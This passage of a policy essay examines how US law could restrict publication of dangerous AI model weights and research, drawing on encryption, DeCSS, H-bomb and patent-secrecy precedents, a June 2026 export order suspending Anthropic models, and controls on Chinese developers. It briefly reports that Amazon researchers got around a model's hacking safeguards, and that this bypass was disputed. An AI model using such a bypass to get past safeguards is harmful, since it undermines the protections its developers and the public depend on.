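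Commerce could try the same with model weights above some level of capability. Like the gun files, weights are ready to use, even by someone who doesn't understand how they work. A paper about a training method is more like a gunsmith's manual, which the exception doesn't cover. With such a rule, the government could stop an American company from posting D and could probably get American websites to remove models they already host.

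The law couldn't recover the copies already made. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* discusses the objection that a ban on released weights would stop only people who obey the law. The objection is mostly right about criminals, who can trade a file privately as easily as Wilson's admirers did. But a very large model needs more hardware than most people own, so many of its users rent computers from companies that obey the law. A ban would make D harder to use on a large scale, even if it did little against a small group with its own chips.

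### Whether code and weights are speech

Wilson's argument came from an earlier dispute over encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. The State Department treated encryption as a weapon and refused permission for both. Bernstein sued and won, according to an article in Lawfare, a website on national security law. The district court held that the program's source code was speech, as the paper was, and that the licensing requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, an official restriction that blocks speech before it happens.

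In 1999 a panel of appeals judges agreed, but only about source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The ruling did not cover object code, the form that a machine runs. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in the meantime, and the case ended without a binding decision.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American courts might treat AI restrictions, notes that courts since *Bernstein* have looked at how far software works as a tool. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that DeCSS, a short program for unlocking DVDs, was speech, but upheld an order forbidding a hacker magazine to post it because the order was aimed at what the program did, not what it expressed. Copies of DeCSS were already all over the internet and stayed there, which shows that a restriction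 on published software can survive in court and still achieve very little.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably covers the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights. The *Lawfare* article on Bernstein also argues against protecting weights. Comparing weights to object code seems fair, since nobody can read a trillion numbers and learn what their author thinks. But another *Lawfare* article argues that language models are speech, and warns lawmakers to be precise about which part of an AI system they are regulating. A third *Lawfare* article takes the middle position that AI systems are tools people can use to express themselves, and so get weaker protection. It points out that a chatbot can describe the mating behaviour of a beetle its engineers know nothing about, so the description is hard to see as a message from them.

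No court has settled whether model weights are speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections either way. Such a system could survive however courts rule on that question.

The Supreme Court described such protections in 1965, in a case about film censorship in Maryland. It said a censor must, within a short fixed time, either issue the licence or go to court to defend a refusal. The censor must also prove that the film is unprotected, and the court must rule promptly. If Congress applied this to weights, officials might have a few weeks to test a model and would have to justify any ban with evidence. Testing for hacking ability in that time looks feasible, since CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. Testing whether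 a model would help someone make a biological virus could take much longer, because it may require trials with people in a laboratory.

### The hydrogen bomb article

A licence for weights would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing the missing steps to D. Papers are plainly speech, and the closest precedent is the article on the hydrogen bomb that *The Progressive* published in 1979. Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and worked from unclassified documents and interviews. The government sued to block publication, relying on the Atomic Energy Act's rule that information about nuclear weapons is secret by default, or "born secret".

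In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. Warren recognised that this was a serious infringement of press freedom, but thought that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war. The magazine appealed. During the appeal, a researcher working for the defence found a report with similar secrets on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, where officials had put it by mistake. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, which contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and the article came out in November.

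The injunction delayed Morland by about half a year. It did not stop Hansen, and the publicity from the trial may have encouraged him. Because the government dropped the case, no higher court decided whether Congress can make a citizen's own deductions secret.

If the government tried to classify AI research, Mark and Scher expect that a court would treat any such scheme as a prior restraint of the most suspect kind. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. This test comes from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government might meet it for instructions for building a working bomb. A paper on cheaper training would be much harder to stop, since any harm would depend on what other people did next and on predictions that experts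 dispute. The researchers who want a treaty banning AI research would need American judges to accept those predictions.

Mark and Scher are more confident about requiring approval before release, similar to the licensing of medicines and aircraft. They think this could survive a First Amendment challenge but would need a new law, because courts now expect Congress to clearly authorize agency decisions of great economic or political importance. They also worry that agencies make rules too slowly for a technology that changes within months. Scher works at MIRI, which wants far stricter limits, so his doubts about classification are somewhat more credible.

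### Secrecy before publication

The government's strongest tools apply to people who have not yet published. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials review new patent applications, and if a defence agency thinks that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep it secret. The order lasts a year, and officials can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who disobeys can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. About 6,000 orders were in force in 2022.

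Officials could in principle have used this power on the transformer. Google filed its first patent application on it in May 2017, about three weeks before the paper went online. But an official reading the application would have seen little more than an improvement in machine translation.

A 1987 case shows how badly secrecy orders work after an idea has been disclosed. Three Israeli computer scientists, including Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, had applied for a US patent on a way to prove one's identity without revealing any secret. The US Army asked for a secrecy order, but by the time it arrived, the researchers had already described the method in lectures in several countries. The order would have required them to warn everyone who had heard about it. They were also foreigners who had done the work abroad. The government withdrew the order within days of learning how widely the idea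 had spread.

AI companies can also avoid secrecy orders by not applying for patents. To restrict methods that companies keep as trade secrets, the government would need something like the "born secret" rule, which applies from the moment someone has the idea but currently covers only nuclear information. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024) lists the Atomic Energy Act among the less promising powers the government could use on AI models.

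A new law of this kind would work best on methods that a few companies had discovered and wanted to keep secret anyway, since those companies would be unlikely to sue for the right to share them with competitors. It would work badly on universities and independent researchers, who would have a motive to sue and a good chance of winning.

### The order of June 2026

The most dramatic use of these powers so far was against models whose weights had never left Anthropic's control. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way around its safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the administration on Thursday, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday.

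The letter required a licence before any foreign person could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version without the hacking safeguards. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so to comply with the export order it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the reported method mostly amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said it had seen the method reveal only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, but Hoefer reports that at least one security researcher who saw the work also disputed that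 it was a bypass. He adds that one news report attributed the order instead to fear that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that officials never raised this concern.

More than 100 security researchers publicly objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work, according to Cyber Security News (2026). iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* also reports the complaint that the limits put defenders at a disadvantage. If comparable models were on sale, as Anthropic maintained, the order took a tool away from defenders without denying attackers much. But the comparison with GPT-5.5 covers only the flaws in the demonstration, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 could do everything Mythos 5 could.

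Open-weight developers kept releasing models after the order. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, according to another article in Lawfare. GLM-5.2 was weaker than Fable 5, but the US government could not shut it off with an order because its weights were public.

The legal basis for the order was doubtful, for reasons the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In three published opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told companies that using software over the internet was not an export if no code or technology changed hands. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none. One of the two rules that Commerce cited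 concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order applied to all foreigners.

No judge ruled on any of this. Legion, an American legal software company with Canadian programmers, sued the government on 23 June, saying in its filing that the loss of Fable 5 threatened its existence (quoted in *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Business Standard). *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the order.

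The government withdrew the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5, and extended access to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, citing Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, report them and work with officials on future releases. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day with additional safeguards, but could at first offer Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce. Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to a government request to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

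The order lasted 18 days, and none of it appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual requirements for public consultation and court review, so officials could act within a day of a telephone call. That speed would be valuable if a company were about to release D, but it also lets a mistaken order do a lot of damage before anyone checks it. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with a fair and transparent process.

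The episode offers some encouragement to anyone who wants to sequester D, because it shows that a government can cut off every user within hours while a single company holds the only copies of the weights. During that time, the government can also keep foreign developers from distilling the model if it can treat access as an export.

### Where export controls can still act

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work once weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is something that many users need and that someone can refuse them. Published weights are no longer a chokepoint, but some of the things people need to improve them, or to run them for many users, still are.

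Chips are the most obvious thing left to restrict. Z.ai needed a great many of them to turn GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, and the November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies is aimed at this kind of work. Stronger closed models are another, because a follower can distill them to improve an open model. American expertise may be a third. The Commerce Department already forbids Americans to support foreign military intelligence services in certain ways, even if the work involves only items that its rules don't otherwise control. An American engineer could therefore break the law by helping such a service adapt a model that anyone may download.

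These controls can slow down people who want to build on a published model. They do almost nothing to stop someone from downloading D and running it on a few chips, so they are useful mainly while the published model still needs considerable development to become D.

### Developers abroad

Most of the leading open-weight models now come from China, where American secrecy orders and release licences have no force. The United States can claim some authority through the hardware. The January 2025 rule covered certain weights that foreign companies had trained on advanced American chips, but it also exempted them if they were published. American officials have accused Moonshot of using such chips to build Kimi K3. If Commerce removed the exemption, it could say that Moonshot had broken American law by posting the weights, but it could not make the company take them down.

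The United States could instead punish the company that released the software. After Kimi K3 came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. A sanctioned developer could lose its American customers and suppliers, which might deter the next release. Sanctions would be less of a threat to a developer that the United States had already cut off from chips.

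The government could also restrict Americans' use of Chinese models, but this would be expensive. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a large service that routes requests to different models, in mid-2026. Alibaba's Qwen models underlay roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. A ban might also be illegal. Since 1988 Congress has barred presidents from using their emergency economic powers to block "informational materials" from abroad, and judges relied on this in 2020 when they stopped a ban on the video app TikTok. Whether weights count as informational materials is as unclear as whether they are speech. In any case, a ban on American use would not keep D from a terrorist in a third country.

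China's government is best placed to stop Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing D. In the summer of 2026 its commerce ministry was reportedly talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on sending weights and training data abroad. In October it proposed new export controls on AI. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing isn't cutting off the supply now but wants to make clear that it can. No ruling like *Bernstein* constrains Chinese officials, so they could forbid a release in advance, but they couldn't recall the models that are already out.
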